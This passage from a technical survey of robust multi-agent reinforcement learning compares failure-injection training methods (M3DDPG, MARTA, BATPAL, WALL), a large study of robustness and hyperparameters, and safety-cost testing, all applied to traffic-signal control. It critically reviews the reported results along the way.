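The ERNIE figure comes from a navigation game in which 50 episodes took 1.829 seconds with the penalty and 1.127 seconds without it. M3DDPG, an older method that trains against the worst actions of other agents, took 3.250 seconds. The figure for worst-case demand follows from the training schedule in the Athens work. None of the three methods adds computation at the junction after training.

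ERNIE is the easiest of the three methods to add when the simulator is a closed product, as long as the developers can edit the loss and differentiate through the policy. Bukharin and colleagues also recommend wide networks, because policies with 128 or 256 units per layer held up better under strong noise than those with 32 or 64. The other two methods suit a team that controls its simulator and has good records of local traffic.

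Tuning may take more computation than the table suggests. Bukharin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by grid search, which means training a policy for each candidate value and comparing the results. All the values of $\varepsilon$ and $K$ they tried beat the baseline, but only in a single task with three random seeds. Li and colleagues examine the effect of such settings on a much larger scale. A developer who picks $\lambda$ by its score under detector noise also needs a different disturbance for the final test, because detector noise has become part of the training.

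## Faulty and hostile team members: injecting failures during training

ERNIE's main penalty prepares a policy for wrong readings. A team member can also act wrongly, because a relay has stuck, its software has crashed or an attacker has taken over its controller. Several methods prepare a team for this by making members fail during training, so that the others learn to cope. It is hard to choose how often members should fail, because agents that see constant failures learn never to rely on each other, while agents that see too few don't learn a useful response.

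### A permanent adversary

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, chose the most pessimistic option. Their method, M3DDPG, extends MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions such as throttle settings, in which every agent has its own central critic during training. M3DDPG trains each agent $i$ as if all the others, teammates included, acted to minimize its reward:

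$$\max_{\theta_i} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} Q^i_M(s, a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i})\Big].$$

Here $a^i$ comes from agent $i$'s own policy, and $Q^i_M$ estimates the agent's current reward plus its worst-case future reward. The same minimum applies at every later step, so the attack continues throughout.

Training against a permanently hostile teammate discourages cooperation. Suppose traffic signals A and B can coordinate so that the cars A releases reach B on green. Coordinating is worth 10 points if B works and 0 if it fails, while acting alone is worth 4 either way. If B fails 5% of the time, coordinating is worth 9.5 on average, and it remains the better choice until B fails 60% of the time. But if B is always hostile in training, coordinating is worth 0, so A learns to act alone. When B fails only 5% of the time in deployment, A then gives up an average of 5.5 points per decision.

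M3DDPG doesn't go quite this far, because an exact search for the worst joint action takes too much computation. It instead takes the other agents' normal actions and shifts each one by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers agent $i$'s estimate fastest. Li, Wu and colleagues tried steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. On a scale from −1 to 1, a step of 0.1 turns a braking command of 0.5 into 0.4 or 0.6, whichever is worse for agent $i$. M3DDPG therefore trains against a disturbance that is always present but much smaller than a complete failure, such as a brake that stops working.

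Li, Wu and colleagues compared M3DDPG with MADDPG in four small games, in which two or three agents played against one opponent. After training, they froze the agents and trained a new opponent solely to lower the agents' reward. The M3DDPG agents scored higher in all four games.

M3DDPG did worse in cooperative navigation, a game without opponents in which agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (Wang and Wu, 2019) compared it with MADDPG and the paper's own method. M3DDPG came last, which Wang and Wu attribute to its unrealistic assumption that all other agents are hostile. However, they trained M3DDPG on the worst of three wind conditions and MADDPG on all three equally, so the wind may explain part of the difference. No agent failed in this test either, so it measured the performance lost to M3DDPG's caution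 but not any benefit when agents fail.

### MARTA: choosing which failures to inject

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTA, a method that adds two learning programs to the training of an ordinary team. The Switcher selects when a failure occurs and which agent it affects, and the Adversary supplies the faulty action.

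1. The agents' policies propose a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and the Adversary proposes a faulty action $f^i$ for each agent.
2. The Switcher outputs 0 for no failure, or the number $i$ of one agent.
3. If it outputs $i$, the trainer sends $f^i$ to the simulator in place of $a^i$. The other agents' actions go through unchanged.
4. The team receives the reward $r$ and the Adversary receives $-r$. The Switcher also receives $-r$, less a cost $c$ if it triggered a failure.
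5. The trainer stores what happened and later uses it to update the team, the Adversary and the Switcher.

The Adversary has two versions. One picks random actions to imitate an undirected fault, and the other favors the actions with the lowest value for the team.

With $g_t$ for the Switcher's output at step $t$, its objective is

$$\max_{\mathfrak{g}} \; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c\,\mathbf{1}[g_t \neq 0]\big)\Big],$$

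where $\mathfrak{g}$ is the Switcher's policy and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[g_t \neq 0]$ equals 1 when it triggers a failure. The best Switcher triggers a failure in state $s$ exactly when

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \;>\; c + \min_{i,\,a^i}\, \max_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} Q\big(s, (a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i})\big).$$

The left side is the team's value when all agents function correctly. On the right, one agent takes the most harmful action and the others respond as well as they can. Injecting a failure is therefore worthwhile only if the damage that remains after the others adjust exceeds the penalty $c$.

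Suppose the road with the three signals has two states, quiet and busy, and that a failure adds waiting cars only in the step when it happens. On the quiet road, 4 cars are waiting if all signals work and 5 after the worst failure, a loss of 1. On the busy road, a long line of cars is approaching B. There, 10 cars are waiting if all signals work, 14 if A fails, 17 if C fails and 22 if B fails, so the worst failure causes a loss of 12. With $c = 0.5$, the Switcher triggers failures in both states. With $c = 5$, it triggers a failure only on the busy road, where it makes B fail. With $c = 15$, it triggers none, so the team trains without failures.

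The cost $c$ is in units of reward, so multiplying the reward by ten makes the same $c$ ten times weaker. It also can't be calculated directly from how often equipment fails, even if an operator knows, for example, that a relay sticks once in 10,000 hours. Mguni and colleagues therefore offer a variant, MARTA-B, with a fault budget, a fixed number of failures that the Switcher may trigger during training. The number left becomes part of the state, so the Switcher can learn to save failures for moments when they do more damage. If the budget replaces the cost entirely, a Switcher with a budget of three and only two busy periods gains by using the third failure on the quiet road, where a cost of 5 would have prevented it.

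In either version, MARTA limits the caution to certain states but doesn't remove it. With $c = 5$, the best Switcher makes B fail every time a long line of cars arrives. The agents would then learn to hold traffic back from B when coordination is most valuable. Soft actor–critic, which trains the Switcher, keeps the Switcher's choices partly random, so the team also meets busy periods without a failure, but far fewer than it would on a real road.

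### What the tests of MARTA show

Mguni and colleagues used four kinds of game. In Traffic Junction, cars must cross a grid of intersections without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, agents can collect food only if their combined level is high enough. In SimpleTag, several pursuers chase an evader. SMAC is the StarCraft combat game. The scores below are from tests with faults, given as averages over three random seeds with standard deviations. Higher is better.

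| Game | Base algorithm | Without MARTA | With MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 |
| Traffic Junction | VDN | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Level-Based Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Level-Based Foraging | VDN | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| SimpleTag | QMIX | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 |
| SimpleTag | VDN | 347 ± 19 | 420 ± 6 |
| SMAC, 3 marines | QMIX | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 |
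| SMAC, 3 marines | VDN | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |

MARTA improved the score in every row. The headline gain of 116.7%, for VDN with three marines, is among the least certain, because the difference is about 1.5 times its standard error. The gain for VDN in Traffic Junction is much more certain, at about 11 standard errors. In Level-Based Foraging, switching from QMIX to VDN helped as much as adding MARTA to QMIX. Plain VDN and QMIX with MARTA both scored 0.94, although the test triggered faults twice as often for VDN.

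To check whether the timing of the failures matters, Mguni and colleagues replaced the learned Switcher with one that triggers failures at random. In SimpleTag, the learned Switcher performed much better. This supports the central idea more directly than the results in the table, which could be due to good timing or simply to training with failures. MADDPG with MARTA added also beat M3DDPG in the same game.

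Another set of tests compared MARTA with EIR, a method in which each agent estimates which teammates have turned hostile. In the matched case, one fixed agent failed at random moments in both training and testing. In the shifted case, the failures changed after training, and any agent could fail at any step of the test. The two methods performed about equally in the matched case, but MARTA did better in the shifted case in all four games. The Traffic Junction tests measured the share of episodes with at least one collision, which is closer to a safety constraint than a reward is.

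The shift changes who fails and when, but the failures remain brief. In training, a failure ends after each step with a fixed probability, for which Mguni and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 0.95. The average failure therefore lasts between about one and two steps, or at most ten seconds for signals that act every five seconds. The tests also draw faults step by step, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6. A stuck relay, by contrast, would repeat the same wrong action for hours. The other signals would have time to detect the fault and change their plan, but the wrong action would also last long enough for queues to grow.

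### How far "plug-and-play" goes

Mguni and colleagues call MARTA plug-and-play, which is accurate for the deployed system. The agents' networks keep their architecture, and the Switcher and the Adversary are no longer needed after training. In their ICML 2026 talk, they report a running time of 1.00 times that of the base algorithm.

The training code needs more work. The trainer must be able to override one agent's action before it reaches the simulator, which is simple if every command already passes through the trainer. It must also train the Switcher and a faulty policy for each agent. The paper's text describes one replay buffer (a store of past experience) that all of these share, but its pseudocode keeps separate buffers for the team, the Adversary and the Switcher. Either way, the trainer must store the action that the simulator received. If it stored B's intended action instead,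 the critic would learn to undervalue that action because of damage the faulty one caused.

MARTA can also slow training. In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA finished with a higher score than QMIX without it but learned more slowly, and its total score over training was 42% worse. The experiments took 80,900 core-hours in total, or about nine years on one processor core, not counting the search for good settings.

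MARTA also has convergence proofs for values stored in a table and for values that are linear in a fixed set of features. Each round of the idealized calculation multiplies any error in the estimated values by at most $\gamma$, so the training game has a single minimax value and repeated updates approach it. Mguni and colleagues say the guarantees do not extend directly to deep networks, which all their experiments use. A table is practical only for very small problems. With queues of 0 to 40 cars, three signals have 68,921 possible combinations and nine have about 330 trillion.

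The lay summary of *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* on the conference website describes MARTA as "practical for real-world deployment in safety-critical settings". MARTA may well be practical for training, but tests with brief faults in four kinds of game are weak support for deploying it where errors can injure people.

### BATPAL: an adversary with an unknown aim

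Both M3DDPG and the harsher version of MARTA assume an adversary that tries to minimise team reward. A real intruder might have a different goal, such as a quick route for one vehicle, and a broken controller has no goal. The best defence against the worst case may work poorly against either. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) therefore introduces BATPAL, a method that trains a team against adversaries of graded severity.

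They first train an ordinary team, the reference team, which scores $V_{\max}$ on average. If an adversary takes over agent $v$ and the others carry on as before, the score falls to $V$, and the worst possible takeover of that agent brings it down to $V_{\min}$. The severity of the adversary is

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the reference team scores 100, and the worst takeover of signal B reduces its score to 20. A takeover that reduces the score to 70 has a severity of 30/80, or 0.375. With four equal bands, this adversary belongs to band 2, along with all others that leave the team between 60 and 80 points.

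For each band, the program searches for the adversary that does the most damage to the team being trained while keeping its damage to the reference team within the band. This search needs separate simulator runs for the two teams. To keep the adversary inside the band, the program adds a penalty that grows without limit near either edge. If the adversary still ends up outside, the update pushes it back.

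Each agent has a belief network that uses the agent's history to estimate whether a teammate is compromised, which one, and in which severity band. The policy receives this estimate along with the observations, so a signal can coordinate normally when nothing looks wrong and become more careful when something does. In the formal model, the history includes past team rewards, which Signal A would need information from the other junctions to know.

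Kazari and Dán also prove a limit on regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score possible against the same adversary. For a team trained against band $k$ of $K$, the regret against any adversary in that band is at most $(k/K)(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$. In the example, this limit is 20 points for band 1 and 80 for band 4. For the most severe attacks, the bands therefore do not improve on ordinary worst-case training. The proof assumes that agents observe the full state and know which band applies, whereas the real team must infer the band from limited observations.

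The tests used two StarCraft battles, Level-Based Foraging and a navigation game. The table gives win rates in one battle with five allied units. MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, has no defence. EIR is built on MAPPO here, and RAP trains against a varied population of adversaries. The last column shows results for a team that knows which attack it faces and has trained against it.

| Attack | BATPAL | EIR | RAP | MAPPO | Attack known |
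|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Mildest band | 66% | 49% | 79% | 58% | 96% |
| Most severe band | 70% | 7% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| New, lowers team reward | 72% | 35% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| New, partly disguised | 52% | 27% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| New, well disguised | 71% | 56% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

BATPAL's advantage was very large against severe attacks, including one that no team had trained on. RAP did better against the mildest band of attacks and slightly better against the well-disguised attack. Against the partly disguised attack, BATPAL was 31 points behind a team that knew the attack in advance, so the description "almost no-regret" fits only some of these results.

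Level-Based Foraging shows more clearly how much preparing for bad team members can reduce performance when there is no attack. Without an attack, the undefended team scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and BATPAL scored 1.00, but RAP scored only 0.71 and EIR 0.59. A team can evidently prepare for bad members without losing much in normal use, at least if it can tell an attack from normal use.

The belief network appears to be important for handling new attacks. Without it, BATPAL's win rate against the new attack on team reward fell from 72% to 33%. The win rate was only 34% when the policy trained with the true severity band instead of an estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that the band describes how much damage an attack does but not what the attack looks like. A policy that trains with uncertain estimates may cope better with an attack that fits no band well.

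BATPAL assumes that at most one agent is compromised and that this agent's aim stays the same throughout an episode, so it doesn't prepare the team for a fault that spreads from one agent to another.

### Wolfpack training: attacks on the helpers

When B fails, A and C may adjust to keep traffic moving, and the team then depends on them. If they fail next, the damage may be much greater than from three unrelated faults. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the test in which ERNIE did badly, builds this sequence into training with a method called WALL.

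The trainer picks an agent at random and replaces its action with the one that has the lowest team value. It then calculates how an update in response to this attack would change every other agent's action values. It treats the agents with the largest changes as the helpers and attacks them for the next few steps. It doesn't consider their distance from the victim, and attacks on the nearest agents were less damaging.

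Wolfpack also limits its attacks to eight steps per battle, with at most two sequences of one step for the initial attack and three for the helpers. To choose when to attack, the trainer uses a Transformer, a type of neural network for sequential data, that learns from stored battles to predict what happens next. It estimates the total damage from an attack starting at each of the next 20 steps, and attacks are more likely to start at steps with higher predicted damage.

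Across six StarCraft battles, a team trained with ordinary QMIX won 98.7% of the time without an attack and 39.4% under Wolfpack. A team trained with WALL won 99.4% and 93.4%, respectively. WALL trained on Wolfpack attacks, although the test used a separately trained attacker, so its results against other attacks are better evidence of general robustness. Against an older attack on single agents, the WALL team won 93.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for ROMANCE, a method designed for that attack.

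A much simpler method also did surprisingly well. Teams trained with randomly chosen agents taking random actions at random times won 63.5% of battles under the Wolfpack attack, compared with 59.1% for ROMANCE, 58.5% for RAP and 52.5% for RARL, which trains against an attacker adapted to the current policy. RAP and RARL also won somewhat less often without an attack (94.7% and 92.5%).

Variations of WALL also suggest that training needs variety as much as severity, and that an adversary can be too strong for a team to learn from. Choosing the first victim at random produced more robust teams than choosing the most damaging one, and attacks focused too narrowly on the worst moments left teams weaker against other attacks. With eight allied units, attacking three helpers gave better results than attacking four, because the larger attack made learning deteriorate. A developer who can't run MARTA,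 BATPAL or WALL should at least try random failures.

### Comparing the methods

| | MARTA | BATPAL | Wolfpack training (WALL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed failure | One agent at a time acts randomly or harmfully, usually for a step or two | One agent has an unknown aim that lasts for the whole episode | One agent fails, then the agents that respond most to it |
| Limit on failures | Cost per activation, or a budget | Severity band | Budget per episode |
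| Added training cost | Switcher and a faulty policy for each agent | Reference team, belief network, an adversary network for each band, simulator runs with two teams | Transformer planner, 3 million training steps after 1 million of ordinary training |
| Added parts in use | None | Belief network | None |
| Kind of test | Four kinds of game, with changes in who fails and when | Four game environments, ten attacks, three of them new to every team | Six StarCraft battles, four conditions including no attack |

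The three sets of scores aren't comparable because the games, base algorithms and attacks differ, so the table is more useful for matching a method to a plausible failure. MARTA suits intermittent faults that can hit any agent, BATPAL suits a member that stays compromised, and WALL suits failures that follow one another. None was designed for a failure that removes several agents at once, such as a power cut at all three junctions.

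Nearly all of this evidence comes from games, and none of it comes from a physical plant. In these games, a failed agent simply takes one permitted action in place of another. A failed drone, by contrast, may fall on another drone, and a car with failed brakes can't carry out any of its usual stopping commands. WALL's 93.4% is an excellent result in StarCraft, but the team still loses about one battle in 15, an error rate that physical equipment can't tolerate.

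*Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) comes closer to physical control. Its connected vehicles learn to merge onto a highway while a fault-injection agent corrupts their observations. In one test, the researchers froze the vehicles' policies and retrained the fault-injection agent against them, so it could find weaknesses that remained after training. The vehicles stayed close to their fault-free performance across the fault patterns. However, these faults affect only what a vehicle observes, so the result doesn't cover a vehicle that acts wrongly. A team protected against disturbances to all its agents may also still be vulnerable to a single bad agent.

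## A study of 82,620 experiments: does robustness to one disturbance carry over to another?

A policy that withstands one disturbance may still fail under another, as ERNIE did under the Wolfpack attack. To study how far robustness carries over, Li and colleagues trained policies on a wide range of tasks, without any robustness method, and tested every policy under the same 13 disturbances.

### How the tests add up

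The tasks come from four simulators. Li and colleagues call them real-world environments because they model existing robots or use recorded data, but the experiments used no physical equipment.

| Simulator | Tasks | What the agents control | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands that push, catch or stack objects | About 80 |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Drones that hold formations, swap places or avoid obstacles | About 1,600 |
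| Traffic | 3 | Signals on a five-by-five grid, or cars driving in a column | About 1,000 |
| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters on a power network | About 200 |

The training algorithms were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. Li and colleagues started from one set of default settings and changed one setting at a time, which gave 34 configurations. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

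Each policy then went through 27 tests. One had no disturbance, 13 measured robustness while a disturbance lasted, and 13 measured resilience from the state that the disturbance had left behind. Six of the 13 disturbances affect observations, six affect actions and one affects the environment. For observations and actions, the error is random, picked at each step to be as disruptive as possible, or picked by an attacker that has learned to do lasting damage. Each of these either hits all agents with a size of 0.1 or a single agent with a size of 0.2. In the environment test, the program draws 50 variations of the simulator's parameters and reports the worst result. The total is

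$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 27 \text{ tests} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ configurations} = 82{,}620.$$

The 82,620 experiments correspond to 3,060 trained policies with 27 tests each. The three algorithms do not appear as a separate factor. The study took about 230,000 GPU hours, or 26 years on a single GPU.

### When a good ordinary score predicts robustness

Developers usually tune a policy for its score in an undisturbed simulator. For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the undisturbed and disturbed scores, which is 1 when the two sets rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation was weaker for disturbances that reduced performance more. This trend was close to linear, with a strength of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (p < 0.001 for both).

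Tuning for ordinary performance is therefore a reasonable defence against mild disturbances but a poor one against severe ones. A plausible reason is that mild disturbances leave the team in situations much like those in training, while severe ones put it in situations it never practised.

The correlation was especially high for changes in the environment, at more than 0.88 for robustness and 0.95 for resilience. A correlation of 0.88 means the ordinary score accounts for about 77% of the variation in robustness. But some of the parameters in this test, such as the penalty for a collision, are part of the scoring rather than the physical world. In the voltage tasks, the upper voltage limit varies between 0.705 and 1.305 and the lower limit between 0.65 and 1.25. If the program draws the two independently, the lower limit is above the upper one in about 41% of draws, and no controller can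 keep the voltage between them. The worst result from 50 draws would then probably come from an impossible task.

The trend was weak for action disturbances (0.37, p = 0.19), mainly because MADDPG was unusually robust when a single agent acted wrongly. Without MADDPG, it rose to 0.69. MADDPG adds noise to actions throughout training, so its agents learn with actions that differ slightly from the ones they chose. MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to observation disturbances. Li and colleagues attribute this to the central critic in these two algorithms, but MADDPG also has central critics, so that can't be the full explanation.

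### Does robustness transfer?

Li and colleagues correlated the scores under each disturbance with the scores under every other. Scores under different observation disturbances tended to correlate, as did scores under different action disturbances. Correlations between disturbances from different categories (observation, action and environment) were significantly lower, both for robustness (F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < 0.001) and for resilience (F(2, 153) = 14.51, p < 0.001). The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them.

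A similar gap appeared between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents, with F(1, 142) = 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience (p < 0.05 for both). A test with small errors at every detector is therefore weak evidence of how the three traffic signals would handle a large error at B alone.

Li and colleagues summarize these results by calling the disturbances uncorrelated, which is stronger than the tests show, because a lower correlation need not be zero. The degrees of freedom imply 156 and 144 data points, but 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, and the 12 that have a one-agent or all-agent version form only 66. The analysis seems to have counted pairs twice, which would make the p-values too small. This matters most for the difference between one agent and all agents in robustness, which was closest to the significance threshold.

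These correlations also come from policies that never trained against a disturbance, so they don't show whether training against one disturbance protects against another. For that, the study relies on two earlier methods. EIR, which prepares a team for members that act wrongly, remained vulnerable to wrong observations. M3DDPG, which trains against small shifts in everyone's actions, failed when one agent's actions changed a lot. Both examples fit the pattern in the correlations. The advice to test each category separately doesn't depend on the exact p-values.

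### Settings that help or hurt

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one training setting had a greater effect than switching to another algorithm. Li and colleagues express the effect of a setting relative to what default training achieved:

$$\text{change} = \frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

If an untrained policy scores −100, a policy trained with the default setting scores −60, and one trained with the new setting scores −40, the change is 50%. If default training had reached only −98, the same gain of 20 points would count as 1,000%. Very large percentages may therefore come from tasks in which default training barely improved the policy. Li and colleagues moved the most extreme values closer to the rest to limit their influence on the averages.

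The table shows the better choice when only one setting changes. The t statistic is the average difference divided by its uncertainty, and all six differences have p < 0.001. The last column gives each setting's weight in a regression on policies with several changed settings. The weight is positive if the setting's effect carries over to the combination and negative if it reverses.

| Setting | Better choice on its own | t | Weight in combination |
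|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Off | 7.01 | 0.89 (for on) |
| GAE | Off | 7.44 | −0.57 (for off) |
| PopArt | Off | 4.84 | 2.05 (for off) |
| Critic learning rate | Higher than the policy's | 10.02 | 0.78 |
| Activation function | Leaky ReLU | 6.31 | −0.24 |
| Early stopping | On | 6.16 | Not in the regression |

With parameter sharing, all agents use the same network, which learns from everyone's experience. But the network has difficulty learning different roles, and every agent has the same weaknesses. It also learns alongside teammates that behave exactly as it does, which is no longer true once one of them is disturbed. In further tests with MAPPO, the effect of sharing on ordinary performance varied widely. Sharing raised the score from 11.6 to 18.6 in a StarCraft battle with three marines, but lowered the score from 17,261 to 12,256 in a simulated four-legged robot with its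 joints divided among agents.

The advice for traffic is inconsistent. The main analysis lists traffic among the environments where agents need different strategies, but the regression results show that sharing helped there because the agents are alike. A developer with three similar junctions should try training both with and without sharing.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a way to judge whether an action was better than usual. It adds up the critic's surprises over the following steps:

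$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_k (\gamma \lambda_{\text{GAE}})^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of future reward in state $s$, and $\delta_t$ is how much better a step turned out than the critic expected. With the default values of 0.99 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$, the $\delta$ from ten steps later still gets 54% of the weight of the current one. This works well if the critic is accurate. When rewards are sparse or erratic, the critic's errors also enter the sum. Li and colleagues suspect that this is why GAE did badly in their tasks. They compared reward records and found steady rewards in the simulated walking robots, where GAE helped a lot, and erratic rewards in the robot hands. The comparison is consistent with their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. The negative weight in the table is another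 reason not to switch GAE off by default.

PopArt rescales the critic's targets during training to keep their size roughly constant, which is useful when rewards grow as the team improves. If the scale of the rewards is already stable, PopArt has little to correct, and it reduced performance in the main study. But in the four-legged robot, removing PopArt lowered the score from 12,256 to 8,716.

The critic's learning rate sets how far each update changes the critic. The default was 0.0005 for both the critic and the policy, and raising the critic's rate to 0.005 generally helped. The critic has to estimate the value of a policy that keeps changing. If it learns faster than the policy, its estimates are less out of date when they are used to update the policy. Using a higher rate for the critic has good theoretical support, and the benefit persisted when other settings changed.

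ReLU and Leaky ReLU are functions that the units of a network can apply to their inputs. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so a unit that receives only negative inputs stops learning. A disturbance may push that unit's input above zero, and the unit then adds an output that training never corrected. Leaky ReLU passes on a small fraction of each negative input, which keeps such units learning. This explanation is convincing, but the benefit of Leaky ReLU disappeared when it was combined with other settings, so switching to it is a low priority.

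Early stopping here means saving the policy at regular intervals and keeping the version with the highest sum of ordinary performance, robustness and resilience. It raised the three scores by 2.85%, 13.62% and 2.48% on average. Robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off, so the last version is often not the most robust. But the study selects the version using the same scores it reports, so the sum can't be lower than the final version's. If 20 saved versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would look about 9 points better than average. Developers need to run new tests on the selected version to find out how much of the gain is real.

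### Tuned settings and ERNIE

For each task, Li and colleagues selected the settings with the best combined score. This raised ordinary performance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. They then used the same settings to train all three algorithms with ERNIE, which penalizes policies that react strongly to small reading errors. This raised ordinary performance by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96% compared with using ERNIE at default settings.

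The settings had been selected without ERNIE, so their success with it shows that they are useful beyond the policies used to select them. It doesn't show that ERNIE itself helps, because both sides of the comparison used it. The result also raises a problem for earlier comparisons of robustness methods, because if developers tune their own method carefully and leave the baseline at default settings, the difference may come from the tuning. A fair comparison would use the same search for settings on both the method and the baseline.

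The average gains come from settings that Li and colleagues chose separately for each task, not from one recipe that works everywhere. All three algorithms are policy-gradient methods, so the results may not apply to value-based methods such as QMIX. Li and colleagues also warn that their findings are general trends that may not hold in every case, so an operator with one power network needs results for that network.

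### Safety can worsen while reward stays normal

Li and colleagues score policies by reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures reward and safety violations separately. It studies teams trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected safety cost below a limit. One such training method, MAPPO-Lag, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the training objective and increases the multiple while the cost exceeds the limit. The limit applies to average cost in training, so a team that meets it then may still exceed it when disturbed.

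In one test, six agents controlled two simulated robot hands. The safety cost rose by 1 for each step in which a certain finger moved too far. Zhu and colleagues introduced small errors, either random or deliberately harmful, into the observations of three agents. Each cell shows average reward followed by safety cost.

| Training method | No errors | Random errors | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
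| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 / 0.0 | 597.4 / 0.0 | 626.6 / 21.4 |
| MACPO | 526.3 / 66.1 | 497.4 / 128.8 | 537.6 / 129.8 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 / 7.2 | 609.7 / 8.1 | 634.9 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 / 26.9 | 501.9 / 46.9 | 552.4 / 46.8 |

Under harmful errors, reward stayed within its normal variation for all four methods, and its average rose slightly. An operator who monitored only reward would have had no reason to intervene, even though the cost rose from 0 to 21.4 for MAPPO-Lag and almost doubled for MACPO.

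Random errors raised the cost for MACPO and HASAC-Lag about as much as harmful errors did, but caused no violations for MAPPO-Lag. The absence of violations under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a team is safe. The harmful errors assume an attacker with full knowledge of the policies, so they show what could happen rather than what an ordinary sensor fault is likely to cause.

Reward and safety can diverge because riskier actions are often more productive. Cars that leave smaller gaps at a junction get through faster, so an error that makes them less cautious can increase the reward. Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring safety cost along with reward, and comparing the cost that the critic predicts with the cost that actually occurs. This requires measuring safety during operation, which is easy for a finger joint, but detecting near misses between cars may need extra sensors.

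Zhu and colleagues also found that the number of affected agents usually mattered more than the size of the errors. Larger errors did not always do more harm, so testing only at maximum severity can miss the worst case.

### A test matrix for three signals

An operator can turn both studies into a test plan for signals A, B and C. Performance is the average number of waiting cars, and the safety cost is the number of times per hour a car brakes hard near a stop line. The severities below are examples, and the operator would set the actual values from fault records and traffic counts.

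| Disturbance | Signals affected | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: wrong car counts | A, B, C or all | Off by up to 1 car | Off by up to 4 cars | Off by up to 12 cars |
| Action: commands not carried out | A, B, C or all | 2% of commands | 10% of commands | All commands for 10 minutes |
| Environment: traffic volume | Whole road | Within 10% of normal | Within 30% of normal | 60% above normal |

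The plan tests each signal on its own because B, in the middle, may matter more than the others. Each observation or action test has a random version and a version in which a program searches for the most harmful errors or the worst moment for them. The 2 disturbance types × 4 choices of signals × 3 severities × 2 versions give 48 conditions, and traffic volume adds 3 more. Each of the 51 conditions is tested once during the disturbance and once after it. Adding one undisturbed test gives 103 tests per policy, or 515 for policies from five random seeds.

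Some invented results show how to read such a matrix:

| Condition | Waiting cars, during | Waiting cars, after | Hard braking per hour, during | Hard braking per hour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 20 | – | 2 | – |
| All counts off by up to 4, random | 22 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Count at B off by up to 4, searched | 21 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| B ignores commands for 10 minutes | 45 | 38 | 4 | 6 |

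The policy handles random errors at all three detectors well. With searched errors at B, the queues look normal, but hard braking is more than four times as frequent. An average over the three disturbed conditions would partly hide this increase, so the operator should set a limit on safety cost for every condition before testing starts.

The last row needs more care because long queues after the fault may mean that the policy recovers badly, or just that ten minutes without control left many cars to clear. To tell which, the operator can run a fixed timetable from the same queues and compare how long each controller takes to return to 20 waiting cars. Different learned policies should also start from the same queues, because otherwise a policy that copes badly during the fault gets a harder recovery test than the others.

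Developers should keep part of the matrix for the final check, for example the searched errors at C and a new set of traffic days. The matrix covers only one disturbance at a time. The 51 conditions form 1,275 pairs, more than most projects can test in full, so it makes sense to start with pairs that share a cause. Heavy rain, for example, both affects the detectors and slows the traffic.

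## Traffic signals on the street: connecting a learned policy to existing controllers

In the examples so far, a policy could switch its signal at any time. At a real junction, the policy has to work with detectors that break and a controller that may block or delay a change.

### The equipment at the junction

Detectors are usually wire loops in the road, cameras or radars. Cameras count cars up to roughly 60 m from the stop line and loops up to about 35 m, according to the US handbooks that Al Rafi and colleagues used. A policy trained with data on every car in the lane may therefore receive much less information on the street.

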